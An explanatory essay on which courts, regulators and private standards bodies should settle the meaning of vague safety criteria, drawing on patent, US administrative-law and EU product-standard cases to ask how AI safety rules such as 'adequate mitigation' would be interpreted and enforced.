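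However, a reversal doesn't show that the trial judge was wrong. Chen (2008) argued in the *Virginia Law Review* that trial judges' readings may often be just as reasonable as the ones that replace them, and concluded that the Federal Circuit should defer to trial judges. Appealed cases also contain an unusually large share of unclear claims, because parties tend to settle when both can predict what a claim means.

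Reversal rates also depend on how researchers count. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) shows how choices in study design can change the results, including in studies of claim construction. If an appeal concerns five terms and the court changes the meaning of one, the reversal rate is 20 percent by term and 100 percent by case.

These numbers show that judges trained to read documents, working from the same file, often disagreed about what hard claims meant. Nobody has compared them with juries, so we can't tell whether juries would have done better. For someone designing a safety regime, the lesson is probably that giving all questions of meaning to one expert court makes the answers more uniform once it has ruled, but doesn't make its rulings easy to predict.

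### Two courts for one patent

In Germany, different courts decide whether a patent is infringed and whether it is valid. Regional courts decide infringement without a jury, and the busiest are in Düsseldorf, Munich and Mannheim. The Federal Patent Court in Munich decides validity, normally with five judges, three of whom have technical training. A regional court must treat a patent as valid while it remains in force, but may pause its case if it thinks the Federal Patent Court is likely to invalidate the patent.

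This arrangement gives the hardest technical questions to technical people. But the regional courts usually finish first, so a company may have to stop selling a product because of a patent that the other court later declares invalid. In *Invalid but Infringed?*, Cremers and colleagues (2016) compared German cases with British ones, where a single court hears both issues. They estimated that in about 12 percent of German infringement cases, one court enforced a patent that another later invalidated. They also found that accused companies were less likely to challenge a patent when doing so meant starting a second lawsuit, especially if they had few resources. The 12 percent may understate the problem because it cannot include bad patents that nobody challenged.

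When separate courts decide infringement and validity, they can also read the same claim differently. The patent owner argues to the infringement court that the claim is broad enough to cover the rival's product, and to the validity court that it is narrow enough to avoid earlier inventions. European patent lawyers compare the owner to an Angora cat, which fluffs up its fur when it attacks and smooths it down when someone examines it. A single court hearing both arguments can hold the owner to one reading.

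In 2021, German lawmakers kept separate courts for infringement and validity but tried to shorten the gap between their decisions. Under the reform, the Federal Patent Court should give its preliminary view of a patent's validity within six months of the owner receiving the challenge, and should send that view to the infringement court. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and now covers 18 EU countries, allows its local panels to decide infringement and validity together. A technically qualified judge joins the panel when the defendant challenges the patent, though the panel may still send validity to another division.

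The appeal boards of the European Patent Office, which grants patents for most of Europe, disagreed about whether to look at a patent's description when the claim seemed clear by itself. In G 1/24, a June 2025 decision about a heated-tobacco product, the office's highest board held that decision-makers must always consult the description and drawings when they interpret a claim to assess whether an invention is patentable. The dispute concerned a "gathered" sheet of tobacco material. The description gave that word a broader meaning than its ordinary one, and under the broader meaning the claim was more likely to cover something that already existed. The ruling brings the office closer to the courts that later enforce its patents. Both should now consult the description and drawings, though they can still disagree about a particular word.

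### Where the comparison with safety regulation fails

A private applicant chooses the words of a patent, and they are hard to change once the patent is granted. The owner can usually narrow a claim later, but US law allows only two years after the grant to apply for a broader one. A regulator that finds an ambiguity in its own rule can amend the rule for the future, as EPA did when it lowered the action level for lead. Judges in patent cases can't rewrite the claims, so they have to resolve much of the ambiguity by interpreting the existing text.

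The consequences of unclear drafting also differ between patents and safety rules. When a court finds a patent claim too vague, the owner loses the right to exclude others, and competitors gain. That gives applicants some reason to draft carefully, although they may still prefer a flexible word that they can stretch later. If a court struck down a vague safety rule, much of the loss would fall on the people the rule was meant to protect, who did not draft it. Courts may therefore be right to try harder to save a vague safety rule than a vague patent claim.

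The narrowness of patents is also part of the argument for deferring to trial judges on facts. In *Teva*, Thomas compared the facts behind a patent claim to the facts behind a statute, on which appeal courts defer less to trial judges. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because statutes generally address the whole public and follow open debate about broad social facts, while only a few private parties, experts and officials consider the technical facts behind a patent. A safety criterion that applies to every frontier developer is more like a statute in this respect. A trial judge's finding about what "substantial" help means to biologists would affect many people who had no chance to give that judge evidence.

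A developer that writes its own safety criteria more closely resembles a patent applicant, because it chooses the words by which others will judge it. But the developer may be free to revise its criteria after a model has failed to meet them, whereas Teva could not add "peak" to its patent claim once Sandoz had challenged it.

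## When a safety rule is unclear, who settles its meaning?

A regulator can amend an unclear safety rule for the future, but if it has already accused a company of breaking the old rule, someone has to decide what the old rule meant. That could be the regulator that wrote it, the body that hears the accusation, or a court. Under American law, who decides depends on whether the dispute is about the wording of a statute, the wording of a regulator's own rule, or a scientific judgement.

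### Loose respirators at a steelworks

Coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, give off fumes that cause cancer. A federal inspector found that CF&I Steel had given 28 employees respirators too loose to protect them. He assessed a $10,000 penalty, citing a rule that required the company to have a "respiratory protection program".

Under the workplace safety statute in the U.S. Code (2010), the Secretary of Labor sets the standards and a separate Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission judges disputes. In one dispute, an inspector cited an employer over loose respirators, under a rule that used the word "program." The Secretary read "program" to include fit. The Commission did not doubt that the respirators were loose, but it threw out the citation. It read "program" as a duty to train employees, because another rule, which the inspector had not cited, dealt with fit.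 An appeal court thought the wording ambiguous and accepted the Commission's reading as reasonable.

In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that courts should accept the Secretary's reading of an ambiguous rule when the Secretary and the Commission offer reasonable but conflicting ones. Justice Marshall reasoned that the Secretary had written the rule and so could best reconstruct its purpose. The Secretary also saw far more workplace problems than the Commission, which saw only the citations that employers contested. Marshall added that a Senate committee had wanted one official to be accountable for making the rules work, and that giving a second body power over their meaning would have made it less clear who was accountable.

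The Commission kept the power to find the facts, apply the rule to them and reject an unreasonable reading. CF&I objected that this arrangement let the prosecutor define the offence. Marshall thought the check for reasonableness protected employers enough, though he accepted that a company might lack fair notice if it first learned of the Secretary's reading from a citation. He left the lower court to decide whether the Secretary's reading was reasonable. He also confined the ruling to workplace safety, since Congress can divide these powers differently elsewhere.

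Marshall's reasons would not always favour the regulator in other fields. A regulator that adopts a text drafted by a standards body has no special knowledge of what the drafters meant. An evaluator that examines every frontier model might see more of how a criterion works in practice than a regulator that hears only about failures. His accountability reason applies better, because a legislature can summon a regulator whose interpretation it dislikes and has less power over a private evaluator.

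### Pilots and a deleted clause

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules for pilots, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) hears pilots' appeals. A statute used to bind the NTSB to the FAA's interpretations of those rules, and to its written guidance on sanctions, unless they were arbitrary or unlawful. Congress deleted that requirement from the statute in the *Pilot's Bill of Rights* (2012), in a section whose heading includes "elimination of deference".

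The deletion changed less than the heading suggests. In the House debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Pilot's Bill of Rights* (2012), the bill's floor manager called the deleted words redundant and said the Board would keep deferring to the FAA under Supreme Court precedent. According to *FAA versus NTSB*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the Board did keep following *Martin* on what the rules meant, but it began to overturn sanctions it found unreasonable. One pilot, James Knight, tested positive for amphetamine after taking his son's pills by mistake. The Board reassessed the sanction and upheld a 90-day suspension instead of the loss of his certificates, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Knight v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), which concerned a later dispute over his legal fees.

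In *Pham v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit curbed that practice. Ydil Pham had left a drug-testing centre without giving a full urine sample. The FAA revoked his certificates, but the Board reduced this to a 180-day suspension, partly because the collector's instructions might have confused him. The court held that the Board could not change the FAA's sanction without finding it "unwarranted in law" or "without justification in fact". The judges reasoned that removing the Board's duty to defer to the FAA did not forbid it from deferring.

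Two years later Trenton Palmer, who had flown below 100 feet near a house to inspect a friend's dirt runway, asked the court to reconsider. Budd (2024), in *Palmer v. FAA Senator Ted Budd Amicus Brief*, argued that Congress had meant to end deference on sanctions and that *Martin* was a poor fit because the Board has its own expertise in air safety. That argument has some force, since the Board investigates crashes. But in *Palmer v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024), the D.C. Circuit followed *Pham* and upheld a 120-day suspension that the Board's own judge had halved. The court contrasted the Board with the mine safety commission, which does not defer because its statute lets the Labor Secretary only propose penalties and has the commission set them.

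A legislature that wants the judging body to interpret a rule independently should therefore explicitly give it that power. Congress did this for a different body, the federal trial courts, in the 2012 statute, which lets pilots appeal to them for "full independent review".

### Statutes after *Chevron*

*Martin* concerned a regulator's reading of its own rule. For statutes, American courts followed *Chevron* (1984), which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous provision even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

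Owners of herring boats had challenged a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for a government-certified observer on board. The fisheries statute provided for such payments in some fisheries but did not mention Atlantic herring. Two appeal courts upheld the rule, one by deferring to the agency and the other on grounds it did not make clear. The Supreme Court sent both cases back. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Court held that *Chevron* violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Judges may consult an agency's reading of a statute, but they must reach their own. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, earlier rulings that upheld particular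 agency actions under *Chevron* still stand.

Chief Justice Roberts left agencies discretion where the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave it to them, either by telling them to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. One of Roberts's examples is a statute that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.

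Instructing someone to define a term is a safer way to delegate than just using a word like "appropriate". People may dispute how much freedom "appropriate" gives, and a court settles that dispute without deferring to anyone.

### Rules and rulings

US courts still give a regulator some deference when it interprets its own rules. SCOTUSblog's *Kisor v. Wilkie* records that the Supreme Court kept this practice by five votes to four in that 2019 case, a dispute over a veteran's disability benefits. But the Court also narrowed it, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) lists the conditions for deference. The rule must still be genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation, and the regulator's reading must be one the ambiguity allows. The reading must also be the regulator's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect fair and considered judgement.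 A reading that a lawyer invents to win the case, or that takes companies by surprise, does not qualify. Even if a reading meets these conditions, the judge must ask whether its character and context justify giving it controlling weight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie* notes.

*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, so who has the final say on a phrase can depend on whether it appears in a statute or in a regulator's rule. If a statute requires "adequate" ventilation without defining the word, a judge decides what it means. If the word instead appears in a ventilation rule that the statute told a regulator to write, the regulator's reading may prevail. Critics have long objected that this deference encourages regulators to write vague rules, because they can fill in the meaning later without consulting the public. *Kisor*'s condition about surprise reduces that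 incentive but does not remove it.

Even an agency's formal ruling may not protect a company that relies on it. The clinic McLaughlin Chiropractic sued the drug distributor McKesson over unsolicited faxes. During the lawsuit, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the statute McLaughlin had sued under did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge treated this ruling as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he should have interpreted the statute himself, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought Congress had required anyone who disagreed with such a ruling to challenge it promptly in an appeals court.

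The majority accepted that Congress can bar later challenges if the statute says so, as some environmental statutes do. Without such a clause, a developer might follow a regulator's published reading of an AI statute for years and then learn in a lawsuit that the reading was wrong.

### Technical judgement

Courts defer to regulators much more on scientific questions. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that waste from power plants would release no radiation once buried. The Commission acknowledged that this was uncertain, but it had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, including that all the radioactive gas in the fuel would escape before burial. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court should generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency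 makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

*Loper Bright* left this deference in place. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. Federal officials had written an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages, and an appeal court faulted it for saying too little about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges interpret a statute for themselves but give deference to an agency's use of the discretion that the statute grants. Decisions about what counts as "significant" or "feasible" were among the judgements he said deserve the most deference.

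Interpretation and technical judgement are therefore as hard to separate as law and fact. Deciding what "significant" means seems like interpretation, and deciding whether a particular effect is significant seems like expertise, but a regulator can often settle the word's meaning while appearing only to assess the effect. The zero-release assumption, for example, was partly a prediction about buried waste and partly a policy on how to treat uncertainty.

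### Who finds the facts when the penalty is money

The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. One of its own judges heard the case, and the Commission ordered a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had a right to a jury, because the claim resembled a traditional fraud suit and the penalty was meant to punish. Agencies don't hold jury trials, as the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) noted, so the regulator has to sue in federal court to seek such a penalty.

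For that kind of claim, *Jarkesy* moves fact-finding from the regulator to a jury. The regulator also loses the deference its findings would have received under the "substantial evidence" test. But the Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed the workplace safety commission to impose penalties without a jury. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished that case, reasoning that Congress had created new duties there, with rules that resembled a building code more than the traditional law of fraud.

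AI safety laws could fall on either side of that line. A developer accused of lying to the public about its tests would have a strong claim to a jury, while one accused of omitting a test that a technical code required would have a weaker claim. It is uncertain how courts will treat the many duties in between.

### Splitting the work in Europe

In the European Union, a national court that is unsure what an EU law means can pause its case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, a procedure called a preliminary reference. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court then applies that interpretation to decide the case. A court whose decision nobody can appeal must ask, unless the answer is already clear or would not affect the case.

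A French dispute over genetically modified crops shows how interpreting a rule and applying it can be split between courts. EU rules on genetic modification exempt organisms produced by mutagenesis, which means altering an organism's own genes with, for example, chemicals or radiation. A farmers' union argued that the exemption should not cover newer techniques. The EU's Court of Justice answered in 2018 that it covered only techniques with a long safety record. Applying that answer in 2020, France's highest administrative court concluded that treating plant cells in a laboratory dish fell outside the exemption. Others objected, the French court asked the Court of Justice again, and in 2023 it replied that growing the cells in a dish was not by itself a reason to deny the exemption. The 2018 interpretation had left open a question that the French court could not comfortably settle just by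 applying it.

EU judges review an EU institution's complex technical assessments without replacing them with their own. They check whether the institution made an obvious error, examined all the relevant evidence carefully and gave adequate reasons. These checks can be demanding. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted a customs duty exemption for an electron microscope it had imported from Japan, which was available only if no European maker sold an equivalent. The European Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts. The Court of Justice struck down the refusal because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope, and because the university had no chance to put its case to them.

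In 2025 the Court of Justice also upheld a ruling that annulled the classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen. An expert committee had used the density of single particles to calculate how the powder would fill the lungs, although the particles clump together and take up more space. An evaluator's conclusion might face similar objections under an EU law on AI. The judges could ask whether the evaluator understood biology and whether it left out something important, but they would not rerun the tests.

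### How an evaluator can get an answer

An evaluator who finds an unclear phrase during an assessment cannot use most of these procedures. American federal courts decide only real disputes, so they would not advise the evaluator on what the phrase means. In Europe, only a court or tribunal can make a preliminary reference, so a private evaluator would have to wait for someone to sue. In practice the evaluator has to ask the regulator, and the form of the answer determines how far the evaluator can rely on it.

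| Route | Who answers | What the answer is worth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, such as a letter or handbook | Usually the regulator's staff | Persuasive, rarely binding | Staff can change it, and a court may disregard it |
| Formal interpretation | The regulator, as its official position | May win deference if it explains the regulator's own ambiguous rule | Slower, and weak protection if the unclear words are in a statute |
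| Referral of a disputed case | A regulator that the law names | Settles the case, subject to appeal | Exists only if the legislature creates it |
| Court ruling | A court, after someone sues | Binding, and often a precedent | Comes long after the assessment |

Guidance is usually the quickest way to settle what an unclear rule means. The US workplace safety agency's letters explain employers' duties but cannot create new ones, according to a notice above *Favorable Supreme Court Decision* (Clark, 1991), a memo about *Martin*. Guidance can still matter in court. Glen Hardwick flew a plane that had one letter of its tail number altered with tape and a certificate that did not match its registration. He argued that these were only paperwork faults. In *Hardwick v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld his 150-day suspension, citing a 2012 FAA legal opinion to support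 the view that a plane can be unairworthy for administrative reasons alone.

A formal interpretation takes more effort because senior officials have to commit the regulator to it. US agencies can publish one without the public comment that a new binding rule generally needs, but they can't use it to add duties. Speed matters when developers replace models every few months. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They also expect that agencies would need new powers from Congress before they could require approval of models.

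EU law on medical devices includes a referral procedure. Private organisations called notified bodies, designated by member states, assess the riskier devices. If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's risk class, the law requires them to refer the dispute to a national regulator for a decision. The assessment can then continue, with the question settled by a public authority rather than by the company or the organisation it pays. An AI law could copy this at little cost if the regulator had enough expert staff to answer quickly.

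### "Adequate mitigation"

Suppose a law requires a developer to have "adequate mitigation" in place before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator finds that the model's safeguards stop 97 of 100 determined attempts to get dangerous instructions. The developer argues that this is adequate because companies that sell synthetic DNA also screen their orders.

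Whether other companies' precautions count as "mitigation" depends on what the term means. If an American statute leaves the term undefined, a court will probably interpret it without deferring to the evaluator or regulator. If the statute tells the regulator to define the term, the court will check only whether the definition is within the regulator's power and properly reasoned. If the term comes from the regulator's own rule, the regulator's official reading may prevail under *Kisor*. Small drafting differences in a federal proposal such as the FRONTIER Act could therefore determine who controls the criterion.

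The figure of 97 is a finding of fact, although it depends on who made the attempts and how hard they tried. Deciding whether three failures in a hundred are few enough is the compliance judgement. A regulator that made this judgement under power granted by Congress could expect the deference described in *Seven County*. A private evaluator could not count on the same deference, because these cases protect public agencies and the Constitution may limit how much of the agencies' power a legislature can give to a private body. If the regulator sought a fine and *Jarkesy* applied, a jury might decide whether three failures were too many.

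In Europe, the Court of Justice could decide whether the DNA companies' screening counts and leave the three failures to the national court. If an EU institution had made the assessment, the judges would check whether it had overlooked anything important, such as an attack method the evaluator never tried.

Before it runs any tests, the evaluator should ask the regulator about DNA screening, just as it should settle the range of acceptable results.

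## How far can lawmakers let private technical bodies write the criteria?

A regulator can put "adequate mitigation" into a rule without knowing what the term should require of a particular model. The people who know often work for developers or private standards bodies, so legislatures are tempted to let them write the details. American courts allow this if a public agency stays in charge. European judges began with a stricter rule, yet EU product law lets private bodies draft much of the detail.

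### Coal producers as lawmakers

In 1935 the US Congress let coal companies make rules for their competitors. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the other producers had to follow those limits. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Courts presume that an official is disinterested, but these producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they were regulating.

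Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices for their own coal, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission. The resulting limit, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, is that a private body may help to regulate only if it is subordinate to a public agency.

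The Court applied the doctrine again in 2025. American telecoms companies pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage each quarter but relies on projections from a non-profit company it appointed to run the fund, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* explains. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC had given its power to that company.

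SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports that the Court rejected the challenge 6–3 because the FCC used the company only for non-binding advice. Justice Kagan noted that the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

That last point makes the ruling less useful to a body that writes safety criteria. Forecasting a fund's costs is mostly calculation, but deciding how much help with a weapon counts as "substantial" is a policy choice. *Sunshine* is the better precedent for such decisions because the Court let private boards propose minimum prices, which are also policy choices.

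### Horseshoes and searches

In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Each rule needed approval from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which at first had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeal courts that have considered the amended rule-making power have upheld it.

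The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its contractor can investigate people, search their property, fine them and suspend them. An administrative judge and then the FTC can review a penalty afresh, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime. The Authority can also sue for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, and the statute gives the FTC no part in the decision to sue.

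Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the FTC reviews the Authority's enforcement too late to be in charge of it. One of his examples was a veterinarian who still had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, where anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law even if the police and the mayor reviewed the fines afterwards.

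The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Sutton's finding that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". In an earlier ruling in the case, his court had reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to control every aspect of enforcement. Duncan answered that an agency cannot use a rule to change a division of powers that Congress wrote into the statute.

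The two courts disagree about whether an agency's unused power to supervise counts. *Consumers' Research* does not settle this, because the FCC chose its own helper and could dictate the terms, whereas Congress gave enforcement powers directly to the Authority. Duncan's argument is more convincing for lawsuits, where the FTC has no statutory role, than for fines, which the FTC can suspend during an appeal and later cancel.

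The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority still operates in most of that court's territory. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked the Supreme Court to step in. The docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) lists 28 August 2026 as the deadline for the other side's response.

A separate objection is that the US Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint federal officers, and none of them appointed the Authority's directors. The Fifth Circuit thought this did not matter because the Authority is private. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that a body issuing binding federal rules exercises government power whatever its legal form. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, Congress would have to change how such bodies choose their leaders, even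 if an agency closely supervised them.

### A brokerage facing expulsion

The Authority defended itself by pointing to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerages and disciplines them. But FINRA works under a stronger regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away its enforcement role and remove its directors for cause.

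In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage, until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. FINRA had accused Alpine of repeatedly breaking an earlier disciplinary order and had begun fast-track proceedings to expel it. An expulsion would have taken effect at once, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business before the SEC could review it. The court held that Alpine was likely to win its claim that expulsion before SEC review was unconstitutional. It still allowed FINRA to hold its hearing, which Judge Walker, dissenting in part, would also have stopped. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

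Under an AI statute, a private evaluator could keep a developer out of the market by refusing to certify its frontier model, while rivals released theirs. If the refusal took effect immediately and the regulator needed six months to review it, the developer could cite *Alpine* to challenge the arrangement. The statute would be easier to defend in court if the regulator adopted the private body's criteria as its own rule, kept the power to change them and heard appeals before a refusal took effect.

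This would slow everything down. It would also give the public little protection if the regulator had too few experts to disagree with the private body. The doctrine mainly tests whether an agency has the legal power to say no, but an agency with that power can still approve whatever it receives.

### Scrap metal and short selling

Europe's version of the limit comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private Belgian bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly supervise their use. It may not delegate a wide discretion that lets someone else make economic policy, because that would shift responsibility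 for the choices to a body that the founding treaty had not put in charge.

The Court relaxed the *Meroni* rule in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, objected that deciding when markets face a serious threat involves the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids. The Court upheld the power. ESMA could act only on a cross-border threat that national regulators had not adequately dealt with, it had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary. Courts could check whether each of these conditions was met.

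ESMA could therefore make difficult judgements within limits the legislature had set. But the Court noted that ESMA, unlike the two Belgian bodies, is a public body created by EU law, so the judgment offers less support for delegating to a private standards organisation.

### From a toy law to a cylinder

EU product law keeps a public institution at the start and end of the process so that standards bodies don't get an open power to regulate. EU legislators first write "essential requirements". One for toys is that parts of a toy for children under three must be too large to swallow or inhale. The European Commission then asks one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for a standard. Their technical committees draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. Under the toy standard, a part fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder a little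 over three centimetres wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat.

The Commission checks the finished text against its request and the legislation. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The text is then a harmonised standard in the full legal sense, and a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An authority that still thinks the product is dangerous has to prove it. A member state or the European Parliament can object to the standard, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

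Manufacturers may ignore a harmonised standard and show in some other way that their toy is safe. Few have much reason to, because they would have to devise and defend their own test. In practice, the cylinder test determines which toys reach children, though it is legally optional and no legislator chose the cylinder's width.

### Cracked floors in Dublin

James Elliott, an Irish builder, put crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which can swell, and the floors cracked. Elliott sued over the quality of the rock, and part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for crushed stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

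In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such standards form part of EU law. EU legislation gives legal effect to compliance with them, and the Commission requests each standard, oversees the work and decides whether to publish a reference to it. However, the Court held that the standard did not settle a contract dispute under Irish law, so Irish judges could find the rock sold unfit for sale without treating the standard as conclusive.

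This gives public judges the final say on what a private committee's text means. It also makes the Commission answerable for texts it did not write. After the judgment, the Commission checked drafts more closely, and standards bodies complained that this was slowing them down. The judgment did not consider whether the system complies with *Meroni*. Its emphasis on the Commission's control suggests how the Court would defend the system, but that defence would be weaker if the Commission merely approved drafts.

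If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies sell their documents and claim copyright in them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on a test for nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to know what the law requires of them and of the companies whose products they use. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards. Standards bodies warn that free access will reduce the sales income that helps pay for drafting.

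An earlier case concerned EU caps on tar and nicotine in cigarettes. EU law requires laboratories to measure both with methods from the International Organization for Standardization, a private body. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understate both, because the test machine leaves open tiny holes in the filter that a smoker's fingers and lips cover. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court upheld the use of the methods. It added that they could not bind the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal, but could bind cigarette companies that had access to them. A private committee's choice about the holes therefore helped to decide how much tar a legal cigarette could deliver, even though Parliament and the member states had set the caps.

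### Standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same method to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The essential requirements for high-risk systems are very open-ended. A system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, its developer must look for bias in the training data, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. Under Article 40, a system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

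The standards that private committees write can also determine whether anyone independent judges compliance. Most developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the developer may do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system before it goes on sale.

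In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that their joint committee on AI missed an August 2025 deadline. That October, CEN and CENELEC said they would let some delayed drafts skip the usual final vote so that the main standards could be ready by the end of 2026.

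EU legislators then postponed the deadlines for developers to comply. High-risk uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI inside products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The committee's delay was a main reason for the postponement, although the committee had no power to suspend the law itself.

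Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver something inadequate. Developers who follow these specifications get the same presumption of compliance that the standards would have given them, and those who depart from them have to show that their own solution is at least as good. This leaves the final decision with a public body, but the Commission would need much of the same expertise that it asked CEN and CENELEC to supply.

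### How many false accusations are acceptable?

Critics object that a toy standard and an AI standard settle different kinds of question. The width of a child's throat can be measured, although someone still has to choose a safety margin, whereas how often software may wrongly accuse people of fraud is a question about their rights. Knowing how to measure the error rate does not qualify an engineer to decide how high it may be. Suppose a benefits office screens 100,000 claims, of which 99,000 are honest. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest claims, 990 families face an undeserved investigation. At 5 percent, 4,950 do.

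The Dutch tax authority ran such a system for childcare benefits, and according to Just Security it wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those of immigrant parents. The article argues that a published limit on errors might have forced a correction sooner. It also notes that the AI Act's requirements can conflict, because the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. Legislators left the choice between accuracy and oversight to the standards, and companies that sit on the drafting committees have an interest in keeping the text loose.

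Defenders reply that legislators could not have written the details themselves, because they would have needed a separate test for each use, including hiring, border control and education, and many of those tests would soon have been out of date. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the Commission's AI Office, note in *MARLA* that a result for a bank's chatbot may reveal little about a medical diagnostic tool. They find no consensus on what level of bias, accuracy or robustness is acceptable in a given context, and warn against fixing standards too early.

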